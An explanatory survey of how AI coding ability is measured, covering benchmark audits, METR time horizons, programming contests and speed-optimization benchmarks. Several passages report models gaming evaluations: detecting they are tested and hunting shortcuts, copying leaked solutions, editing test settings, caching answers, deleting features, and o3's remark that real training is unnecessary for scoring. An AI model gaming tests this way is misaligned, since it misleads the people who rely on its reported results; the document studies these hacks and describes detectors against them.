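OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had designed with longer tasks and more edits across several files. Of its three sets of tasks, developers usually report results on the public one, which has 731. A second set uses code that is not publicly available, and Scale Labs is keeping a third, with 858 tasks, for later analysis. On the public set, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal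 from noise in coding evaluations*, which Verdent dates to July 8, 2026, describes the method:

1. An automatic filter read the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and picked out 286 suspicious tasks.
2. Coding agents investigated each of these several times. They could run the tests and look through the project, which helped them tell a vague description from one that a programmer could understand by reading nearby code. A researcher made the final decision, and this process marked 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken.
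3. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks. They first formed their own opinion from the description, the tests and the reference patch. They marked 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken.

The faults were mostly of four kinds.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Over-strict tests | The tests require details that the task never mentions | Too low |
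| Underspecified description | The description omits something that the tests check and that nobody could reasonably guess | Too low |
| Weak tests | The tests check only part of the requested change | Too high |
| Misleading description | The description points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Too low |

SWE-bench Verified has clear examples of the first two. One task is to improve pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and its tests load a function named `get_annotation`. The description doesn't mention that name, so a working solution that gives the function another name crashes the tests. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two.

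OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro was broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. It had a commercial interest in the matter, since its GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% in R&D World's June table, compared with 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. However, the engineers judged the benchmark even more harshly than OpenAI's agents did. The audit looked closely only at the 286 tasks that the filter had picked out, so it could have missed faults in the other 445.

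The audit also suggests that the top scores have little room to rise legitimately. The engineers labeled about 66% of the tasks as sound and identified weak tests as the main fault in another 9.4%. A model that solved all the sound tasks and passed all the weakly tested ones would score about 75%, or about 77% using the agents' labels. Mythos 5 scored above both figures, so if the labels are right, it passed some tasks by guessing well, remembering the answer or finding it.

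Some models look for existing solutions to test problems. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from a project's history of changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Snorkel AI (2026) looked for signs that models recognized they were being tested on a benchmark. It found them in 49.0% of Fable 5's attempts, 16.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 2.0% of GPT-5.5's. Models that recognized the test tended to look for shortcuts, most often an existing solution.

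Over-strict tests therefore understate what a model can do, while weak tests and leaked answers overstate it. The errors don't simply cancel out, because they affect models differently. For example, a model that remembers `get_annotation` passes where an equally good model that doesn't remember it fails. Some newer benchmarks try to prevent both kinds of error. One is DeepSWE, which Epoch AI describes as having 113 newly written tasks whose solutions never enter the public projects. Its hand-written checks test what the program does, regardless of how it is written.

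### Whole programs

A bug fix of a few lines is weak evidence of whether a model can design software. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) therefore has models rebuild 200 existing programs from scratch, ranging from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. The model gets the user instructions and the finished program, which it can run but not read. It can choose any programming language and design.

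To make the tests, an agent ran each original program on many inputs and recorded what the program did. There are 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. This design avoids most of the faults that OpenAI found, because a model can run the original program to check what its own version should do. The tests are also fairly thorough. On a sample of 100 projects, they ran 79.7% of the lines of code on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests.

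Yang and colleagues tested nine models in May 2026, and none rebuilt any program perfectly. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. The six-hour limit rarely caused these failures, since models submitted their work without being cut off in 98.1% of runs. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all its code at once and stopped after a median of 17 commands. Yang and colleagues give no human score for comparison. The original programs had a median of 22 contributors and were almost eight years old, so a skilled programmer working alone for six hours would surely fail most of these tasks too.

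Stronger models have come out since, but their scores can be misleading. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's safeguards sent all of Fable 5's ProgramBench tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8, so any score listed for Fable 5 is Opus 4.8's. Models with internet access can also cheat. Yang and colleagues allowed access but told models not to cheat, and for three of the four models their judges still flagged 20% to 36% of runs, mostly for looking up the original source code.

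FrontierSWE gives models more time and partial credit. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks, which include rewriting the version-control program Git in the language Zig and training a weather forecasting model. An agent can work on each task for up to 20 hours and gets a score from 0 to 100%. The published figure is the average over five runs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists these scores:

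| Model | FrontierSWE v2 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.3% |

A half-finished program can earn points on the benchmark where Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, so that score doesn't mean it finished about 70% of the tasks. ProgramBench's main measure would give the same program no points. Most of the difference between the two benchmarks' headline scores could come from this difference in scoring and from the newer models.

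### Time horizons

Percentage scores on different benchmarks can't be compared, and they stop being informative once models approach 100%. METR instead measures ability in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time the task takes skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation.

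METR first pays professionals to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one hour and four hours average to two. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. With *t* for the human time and *h* for the 50% time horizon, the curve has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

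where *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with a horizon of two hours, and let *b* be 1. It has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, 33% on a four-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. On a half-hour task it has an 80% chance, so its 80% time horizon is only 30 minutes.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks of about its own horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

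In November 2026, METR updated its estimates with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold a year.

In METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these abilities are "getting harder to measure". To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR then had, and the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. METR later warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. Longer tasks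 help, but a single human attempt at a week-long task takes a week of an expert's time, and many attempts fail.

The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In March, METR (2026) calculated that correcting errors in the human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

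The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

Even if AI time horizons double at a steady rate, the models may not be improving steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement, but needs much more to raise it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

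People who depend on software usually want to know what a model can do 99% of the time. METR (2026) estimated that measuring this would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, with well under 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, a perfect model would score 98% and appear to have no 99% time horizon. About 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, far more than this standard allows.

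METR's standard tasks are also easier to check than most work. They are self-contained, whereas a project that lasts months usually involves other people. For the November update, METR tried some tasks that depend on judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecast of when AI will take over programming depends heavily on whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that depend on judgment.

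### What the tests leave out

Not all coding tests measure how fast a program runs. ProgramBench doesn't measure running time or memory use, so a model could pass with a version that is hundreds of times slower than the original or needs far more memory. FrontierSWE includes some performance tasks, and other benchmarks measure only running time.

Unwritten requirements are harder to include in a benchmark. The experts who prepared SWE-bench Verified removed over two-thirds of the original tasks, partly because the descriptions were unclear. This made the benchmark fairer but less like everyday work. A benchmark graded by tests also can't account for a maintainer's reasons for rejecting a change that passes them.

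Readability doesn't affect the score either. Among ProgramBench solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median was 1,173 lines of code in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the human originals. Models wrote far fewer functions than people did, and their functions were longer. Some of the difference in code length is probably due to features that the models never built. The rest could make the programs easier to read, because there is less code, or harder, because the code is concentrated in a few files. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark that supplements its tests with a scoring guide, written by the projects' maintainers, for style and project conventions.

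## Programming contests against the best humans

Benchmarks seldom show how a skilled programmer would have done on the same tasks. In a programming contest, some of the best programmers in the world get the same problems and time limit as the AI, and a computer scores everyone's programs. The problems are new, so no model can have memorized the answers. In 2022 the best AI performed as well as an average contestant. By August 2026, AI systems had beaten the top humans in both main kinds of contest.

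### Exact answers and best scores

In an algorithm contest, every input has a right answer, and a program has to find it within limits on time and memory. The limits usually rule out the obvious method, such as comparing every pair of items to find duplicates in a long list. Contestants can't see the test inputs, so they need a method that works on any valid input.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of two leading student contests. In the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school students compete individually on three problems in each of two five-hour sessions. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks with different limits on the input, so a slow program can still earn points on small inputs. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem. In the International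 Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer for five hours, and a program earns nothing unless it passes every test.

A heuristic contest instead sets one problem for which nobody can compute the best possible answer, such as planning routes for a large fleet of delivery vans. Each program produces an answer, and better answers score higher. The Japanese company AtCoder runs such contests, which last from four hours to two weeks and typically attract about 1,000 programmers, according to Sakana AI, which enters its own agents. Many of the problems resemble real ones in logistics and factory scheduling. The winning program may still be far from the best one possible.

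### From average contestant to gold medal

DeepMind's AlphaCode reached the top 54% of competitors on the contest site Codeforces in 2022. It relied on writing a great many programs for each problem, discarding those that failed the examples in the problem statement, grouping the rest by behavior, and submitting programs from different groups.

In 2024, OpenAI's system scored about as well as the median contestant at the International Olympiad in Informatics and narrowly missed a bronze medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025) reports that OpenAI's 2025 system came sixth against 330 humans, with the same time limit and 50-submission limit as they had. OpenAI had trained a special model for the 2024 contest, but in 2025 it used general reasoning models, one of which had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

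At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. It solved 11 of them on the first attempt at each and the hardest on the ninth, according to OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025). GPT-5, which was already publicly available, produced the 11 correct first answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems, which would have placed it second among the university teams, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

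### Two heuristic contests in 2025

The AtCoder World Tour Finals bring a dozen of the world's strongest competitive programmers to Tokyo each year. In 2025 an OpenAI model joined the heuristic final and led for most of its ten hours. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it near the end and finished 9.5% ahead, with about 1.81 trillion points to the model's 1.65 trillion, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm final.

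On December 14, 2025, Sakana AI's ALE-Agent came first in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, a four-hour event with 804 human entrants. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the agent had finished 21st of about 1,000 in another AtCoder contest in May. In December, it sent 2,654 requests to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro, or about 20 a minute. It wrote many programs at once, summarized what had worked, and used the summaries to write the next ones. It submitted nothing for the first two hours, then immediately took the lead. The run cost about $1,300.

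One win didn't make ALE-Agent the strongest contestant overall. Its rating across all its AtCoder contests would have put it 66th among active users.

### The AtCoder finals of July 2026

The 2026 heuristic final lasted two days. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* explains that the standings during the contest were provisional. Afterwards, AtCoder ran each contestant's last valid program on new inputs, so a program tuned too closely to the earlier inputs could drop in the rankings. The organizers also chose a problem designed to help humans, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), but OpenAI's system still won. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

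The algorithm final took place the next day. The 12 human finalists and OpenAI's system had seven hours to solve five problems, and the system solved all five. The point values come from AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*.

| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Human finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | solved quickly | solved by the runner-up |
| B | 900 | solved quickly | solved by the runner-up |
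| C | 1,500 | solved quickly | nobody solved it |
| D | 2,500 | solved after about three hours | solved by the runner-up |
| E | 2,500 | solved last | nobody solved it |
| Total | 8,300 | 8,300 | 4,300 for the runner-up |

The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system had typically solved every problem from earlier AtCoder contests in less than an hour. This time, it was still stuck on problems D and E after two hours and several failed attempts. No human had solved more than one problem by then. Dębiak said that AI used to either find a solution quickly or be completely helpless, but had now moved past that stage.

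The runner-up, who competes as tour1st, can only have reached 4,300 points by solving A, B and D, so at least one human solved D. The system needed three hours for that problem, but it easily solved C, which no human did. Problems that are hard for people aren't always hard for AI, and vice versa.

Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that the model was comparable to GPT-5.6. The model had no internet access, and a small harness let it spend more computing power on each problem. OpenAI has not disclosed how many processors the model used or what the run cost. Minaiev also said that OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

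AtCoder had offered an extra 600,000 yen in each division to a human who finished first and beat the AI. Nobody won it, and the organizers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards instead.

### The 2026 Olympiad

In August 2026, Xu Qiwen of China won the IOI in Tashkent with 498.27 points out of 600, ahead of nearly 400 other contestants, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). A system that Ficek and colleagues built at the chipmaker Nvidia scored 535.4 on the same problems. The team ran it during the contest, before the problems were public, under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the students. The IOI didn't supervise the run or include it in the rankings.

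The system worked in five rounds for each problem. In each of the first four, it wrote 200 programs and submitted ten that differed as much as possible. The contest returned a score for every subtask, and the system used these scores and a few of its best programs so far in the next round. In the last round, it wrote 1,000 programs, ran them on 100 test inputs it had made, and submitted the ten that ranked highest. In total, it could write 1,800 programs and make 50 submissions.

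Ficek and colleagues compressed the model so that it could make more attempts. This lowered its average score for a single attempt at the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% but let it write 3.7 times as fast. On the same problems, an earlier version of the model scored 304 points with one attempt at each, well below the gold-medal threshold of 438.3, and 502 after five rounds. This is strong evidence that machines can outdo people by testing many candidates.

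The victory over Xu was less secure than the 37-point margin suggests. After the contest, the team ran a simpler version of the system five times on the same problems. It averaged 521.72, but its lowest score, 495.0, would have lost to Xu.

### Compute, sponsorship and throwaway code

AI is now better than the best humans at programming contests that last from a few hours to two days, with fully specified problems and automatic scoring. Contests test both correctness and performance, since wrong or slow programs lose points. They hardly test task fit, because the problem statement contains everything a contestant needs to know, and legibility doesn't affect the score.

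One objection to these results is that the AI systems and the human contestants had very different resources. Nvidia used up to 760 of its GB300 processors at once, and Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that this was not an equal-resource comparison. The best counterexample is ALE-Agent, whose $1,300 cost would be small for a company that wanted a better production schedule, though it won against a weaker field than the one in the Tokyo finals. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether its July programs were worth the money without knowing what they cost, but they were better than anything the finalists wrote in the same time.

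The time limit also matters. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* names maroonrk as the writer of the July algorithm problems. The writer presumably had a solution to each problem. If so, the system's solutions were not beyond human reach, but the system found them all in seven hours and none of the 12 experts did.

OpenAI sponsored the AtCoder finals in both years, which is another reason for caution. Heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) mentions that Dębiak used to work for the company. But a computer scores the programs, and OpenAI lost the 2025 final. In 2026 the organizers tried to choose a problem that would help the humans. And Nvidia's result came from a different contest, although Nvidia has its own commercial interest in showing what its processors can do.

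A bigger risk is that companies publicize only the contests their AI wins. Sakana AI avoided this by publishing ALE-Agent's whole contest record, including the contests it didn't win.

For everyday programming, the most important objection is that contest code is thrown away. Nobody has to fix or extend it later, so contestants have no reason to make it easy to change. Dębiak describes AtCoder's algorithm problems as heavy on thinking but relatively easy to implement. Winning there is weak evidence that a model can organize a large program. Ficek and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to other kinds of programming.

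However, OpenAI's general models did well in the 2025 student contests, so the ability doesn't seem to depend on special training for each contest. Finding a good method is also part of a programmer's job, though a smaller part than it is in contests.

### How ALE-Agent's program worked

The problem in Contest 058 involved machines that produce apples, machines that build those machines, and so on. A program had to decide what to upgrade at each of 500 steps. An early upgrade keeps adding to later production, like compound interest. Even with only two choices per step, there would be about 10¹⁵⁰ possible plans, far too many to try.

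ALE-Agent's program first built a plan with a greedy method, which takes whatever looks best at each step. A purely greedy planner would undervalue a machine that isn't running yet, so the program gave such machines a "virtual power", as if they were already useful. It then improved the plan by simulated annealing, which searches by making random changes, much as STOKE does.

Small changes work badly here because switching the investment from one series of machines to another takes many coordinated steps, and a plan halfway through the switch may be worse than either the old plan or the new one. ALE-Agent's program therefore also made large changes, rebuilding much of the plan at once with the greedy method. Many small optimizations, such as tables of precomputed results, let it examine more plans within the time limit.

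Sakana AI calls this a novel algorithm that beat the organizers' intended solution. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests, agreed that it went beyond what the problem's author had expected. But Iwata noted that the human runner-up, yosupo, had also used large changes. ALE-Agent's advantage seems to have come from more varied ways of making them.

Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models because a good greedy method requires insight gained from experiments. After reading the agent's logs, Nochide saw no sign of that insight and thought humans were still better at the greedy part. The agent had instead tried a vast number of promising variations and found a clever form of annealing that Nochide hadn't anticipated.

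Experts could therefore follow this winning program well enough to explain why it won. They had unusual advantages, since Nochide had written the problem, Iwata ran the contest series, and the agent had left a detailed record of its work. AtCoder planned to have an AI explain the submitted code to the audience during the broadcast of the 2025 finals.

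## Making existing software run faster

Performance engineers usually start with a working program and have to make it faster without changing its results, whereas contest programmers write programs from scratch and discard them afterwards. A large program often spends most of its time in a small part of its code, called the bottleneck, and finding that part can be much of the job. Several benchmarks compare an AI's change with an expert's change to the same program, so they come closer than contests to comparing AI with skilled programmers at work.

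### A hiring test for performance engineers

Since early 2024, Anthropic has used a take-home test to hire engineers who speed up its AI software. More than 1,000 candidates have completed it, and dozens now work at the company. Hume, who designed the test and is a lead on the company's performance team, describes in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* how Anthropic's own models kept catching up with the candidates.

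Candidates speed up a program for a chip that exists only in simulation but resembles the specialized chips that run AI models. In each clock cycle, its basic unit of time, the chip can carry out several different instructions, and one instruction can process several numbers together. The score is the number of cycles the program needs, so lower is better. It doesn't depend on how fast or busy the computer running the simulation is.

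Suppose a program has to load, double and store each of 100 numbers. At one step per cycle, this takes 300 cycles. If the chip can load one number, double another and store a third in the same cycle, the program finishes in 102 cycles. If each instruction also handles eight numbers, the program has 13 groups to process and finishes in 15 cycles. The real task is harder because the program follows many paths through a tree of data, and some steps need the results of earlier ones.

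By May 2025, more than half the candidates would have scored higher by giving the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every candidate within the four-hour limit. Hume made the test harder and cut the limit to two hours, but Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result for that time. The person who achieved that result had relied heavily on Claude 4, so the model matched a skilled engineer working with an AI assistant.

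The first five results below are Hume's. The last two come from Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, which describes a public leaderboard for the test. The leaderboard isn't affiliated with Anthropic.

| Model | Time and conditions | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | many hours, extra computing power | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | one casual session | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours, extra computing power | 1,579 |
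| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours, extra computing power | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | many hours, improved harness | 1,363 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours | 1,378 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 |

The two-hour test starts with a program that takes 18,532 cycles. The best human result in two hours is about 1,790 cycles, roughly a 10× speedup.

When Hume published these results, the best human with unlimited time was still ahead of every Claude model. It isn't clear whether that is still true, because Anthropic (2026) describes the human record as "substantially better" than 1,363 cycles but won't reveal the number. Fable 5's program needs 999 cycles, 27% fewer than 1,363, so it has passed the human unless the human record is 999 or lower. Paradigm lists the 999 as a single run that others may not be able to reproduce.

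Opus 4.5 needed a hint to reach its two-hour score. In under an hour it made all the common improvements, then stopped after concluding that the chip's memory could not deliver data any faster. Most people reach the same conclusion, but there are tricks for getting around this limit. When Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, it found the trick itself after further reasoning.

Hume then looked for a test the model would fail. One candidate came from a difficult piece of Hume's own work, rearranging data on a chip. Opus 4.5 avoided the rearrangement altogether, in a way Hume had not thought of. Hume changed the problem to rule this out, and the model solved the new version once it had more time to think. It failed only on puzzles that had to be solved with a tiny, strange instruction set, where Hume's colleagues did better. Hume's explanation is that many engineers have struggled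 with rearranging data, so the model had plenty of examples to learn from, whereas the puzzles were new to everyone.

Hume says Anthropic's performance engineers still have plenty to do. Their work now includes hard debugging, system design, and making Claude's code simpler and more elegant.

### Matching an expert's change

Hume's chip is simulated, and the program for it is small. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests the same skill on real software. Its 102 tasks come from the histories of ten open-source projects, where experts had made changes that sped up the code a lot. The projects include NumPy, which handles large tables of numbers, and llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers. The AI gets the code as it was before the expert's change, plus a test that runs slowly, and has up to three hours to make the code faster.

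A task counts as solved if the results are still correct and the AI reaches at least 95% of the expert's speedup. For example, if the expert cut a job from 10 seconds to 2, the AI's version has to finish in about 2.1 seconds or less. A version that takes 3 seconds does not count as solved, even though it is more than three times as fast as the original.

In 2025, the best model that Shetty and colleagues tested solved less than 5% of the tasks with one attempt at each. By the end of April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 41%.

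*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for partial success. It contains 498 tasks from nine Python projects that scientists and data analysts use, and scores each task by dividing the AI's speedup by the expert's. If the expert made the program 5 times as fast and the AI made it 1.2 times as fast, the ratio is 1.2/5 = 0.24. A ratio above 1 means that the AI beat the expert.

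The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratios, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/ratio. This average depends heavily on the worst results. Suppose an AI has ratios of 2, 1 and 0.05 on three tasks:

- The ordinary mean is (2 + 1 + 0.05)/3, or about 1.02, which suggests that the AI is slightly better than the expert.
- The harmonic mean is 3/(1/2 + 1/1 + 1/0.05) = 3/21.5, or about 0.14.

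Averaging this way makes sense because a large slowdown on one program can far outweigh a speedup on another. If each of the expert's three programs takes one second, the AI's take half a second, one second and 20 seconds. Running all three then takes 21.5 seconds instead of 3.

The formula also explains how GPT-5.2 could beat the expert on 52% of the tasks but score only 0.148 overall. It broke the program's tests on 11% of tasks and made the program slower on another 3%. When a change breaks the tests, Ma and colleagues score it as if the AI had left the program alone, so if the expert made the program 20 times as fast, the AI's ratio for that task is 1/20, or 0.05. One expert change made a program about 249,000 times as fast, so Ma and colleagues set a minimum ratio of 0.001. Even with that minimum, a model that exactly matched the expert on 497 tasks and got the minimum on the last one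 would score only 0.33.

The "expert" solution in these benchmarks is a single patch that a project accepted. The engineer who wrote it may have had only an afternoon to work on it, and probably wanted code that was easy to maintain as well as fast. The engineer also had to notice that something was slow, while the benchmarks give the AI a slow example to work on. Beating the patch on speed is therefore easier than beating the best a skilled engineer could do if speed were the only goal.

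### Wrong functions and shortcuts

Ma and colleagues also found that the models often edited the wrong parts of the code. More than 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the models never edited, although the models and experts changed the same files more than half the time.

The models also tended to stop too soon. They had up to 100 actions per task, but when they did worse than the expert, they typically finished after 30 to 50. They seemed to accept the first clear improvement, much as Opus 4.5 did on Hume's test. Shetty and colleagues found that models also stopped early on GSO, where three-quarters of attempts ended before step 100 despite a budget of at least 200. One possible remedy is to start a fresh session with a written summary of the previous one, which sometimes led to further speedups in a small trial described in *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026).

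When the models did find the right place, they often added a shortcut for special cases instead of making the general case faster. One task involves pandas, a Python library for tables of data. When pandas compared two columns, it converted the results to a slow format. The expert avoided the conversion for all columns and made the program 20.5 times as fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided it only for columns with no missing values and made the program 2.3 times as fast. Other models stored an answer to reuse it instead of recalculating, or wrote code that was fast only for data of the exact shape used in the speed test.

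Some of these changes would cause trouble later. Models replaced a library's functions for the whole program, which can break other code that relies on them. In a task to convert a pandas column to a dictionary, the expert made the code 1.38 times as fast by using an existing function. GPT-5 mini made it 1.98 times as fast by writing its own conversion, but the maintainers would have had another special method to look after.

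GSO also found a weakness in low-level code. Much fast Python software relies on code written in C or a similar language. With ten attempts per task, OpenAI's o4-mini matched the expert on 21% of the tasks that involved only Python, but on 4% of the others. Working out what to do was only part of the difficulty. When Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini a description of the expert's plan, its success rate with a single attempt rose only to 5.7%.

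Even in 2025, the models sometimes produced better optimizations than the expert. In one image-processing task, the original program decompressed whole frames to get information about a file. The expert added a simple check, while o4-mini rewrote the code to read only the information it needed, so the work grew in proportion to the file's size instead of its square.

These failures come mostly from older models, and newer ones may have fewer. A profiler, which shows how much time a program spends in each function, might help models find the code that needs speeding up. *PerfAgent* (2026) describes an agent that uses a profiler to guide repeated rewrites.

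It is harder to tell how much profiling helps. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) examined 480 attempts by five agents to speed up scientific programs. The program became at least 1.25 times as fast in 45% of attempts where the agent used a profiler, 37% where it only timed the program, and 12% where it did neither. But better models measure more, and some tasks are easier to measure. After the paper adjusted for these differences, timing the program increased the running time saved by about 4 percentage points, and the true effect could have been zero.

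### Cheating the clock

Speed tests are prone to reward hacking because a program can finish sooner by skipping the calculation it is supposed to do. When Anthropic released its take-home test to the public, every first-day entry below 1,300 cycles was invalid because a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. Anthropic gives an example of how this can happen without any obvious intention to cheat. The simulated chip has a single core, or processing unit, but its code supports several. A model writes a program for several cores, gets no speedup, treats the single-core setting as a bug, and "fixes" it.

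Other cases look more deliberate. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a post on LessWrong, describes ten attempts by OpenAI's o3 to speed up a program that trains a language model. The post reports that a judge marked all ten as reward hacking. In one message, the model wrote that "real training is unnecessary for scoring".

Some hacks also pass the correctness tests, so Shetty and Jain (2025) built a detector for GSO. It works like this:

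1. It collects the tests, the expert's change, the model's change and a set of rules on what counts as cheating.
2. It asks GPT-5 several times, independently, whether the model's change is a hack.
3. It takes the majority verdict.

Shetty and Jain tuned the system by checking hundreds of its findings by hand. On average, it marked 30% of a model's attempts as hacks. The correctness tests caught many of these, but 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed, and for o3 the share was as high as 30%. The models stored answers from earlier runs, wrote code that worked well only on the test data, and deleted features.

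GSO's 95% rule filters out many of the remaining hacks, because crude tricks seldom match an expert's speedup on every test. GSO now also publishes a second score that leaves out the hacks it detects. Ma and colleagues blocked two tricks: saving results between timed runs and checking whether the program was running inside the benchmark. *PERFOPT-Bench* also reviews how the agent reached its result, after finding that some of the largest speedups came from shortcuts.

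### An audit of the benchmarks

Even a genuine speedup can be hard to measure. Hume's simulator counts cycles exactly, but on a real computer a program's running time varies with the processor and with whatever else the machine is doing. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how much this matters. They ran the experts' changes for 740 tasks three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, and applied each benchmark's own rules for valid tasks.

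| Benchmark | Tasks | Expert's change always faster than the original | Task always valid under the benchmark's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |

GSO's low figure in the last column looks worse than it is because its rules require a speedup of about 1.2× on every test. A change could fall short of that threshold on one machine and still be a clear improvement. The typical expert change in GSO cut running time by 54%.

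The gap between experts and AI in *SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is weak evidence that the experts were better. The paper reported that the experts' changes gave an average gain of 10.85%, compared with 2.26% for the best AI system, which ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Chen and colleagues repeated the measurements, the median expert change cut running time by only 0.03%. SWE-Perf times the projects' ordinary tests, which mostly check correctness and often finish in a fraction of a second, so random variation in timing can easily hide a speedup.

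Chen and colleagues then compared the scores of eight models that had results on both GSO and SWE-fficiency by April 30, 2026. For SWE-fficiency, they also tried raising the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, so that one bad result could not outweigh hundreds of good ones.

| Model | GSO: tasks solved | SWE-fficiency: tasks where the AI beat the expert | SWE-fficiency: official score | SWE-fficiency: score with a minimum ratio of 0.5 |
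|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 52% | 0.155 | 0.952 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 52% | 0.148 | 0.944 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 43% | 0.225 | 0.904 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 47% | 0.102 | 0.888 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7% | 33% | 0.116 | 0.767 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 37% | 0.106 | 0.818 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 46% | 0.157 | 0.867 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 8% | 0.031 | 0.613 |

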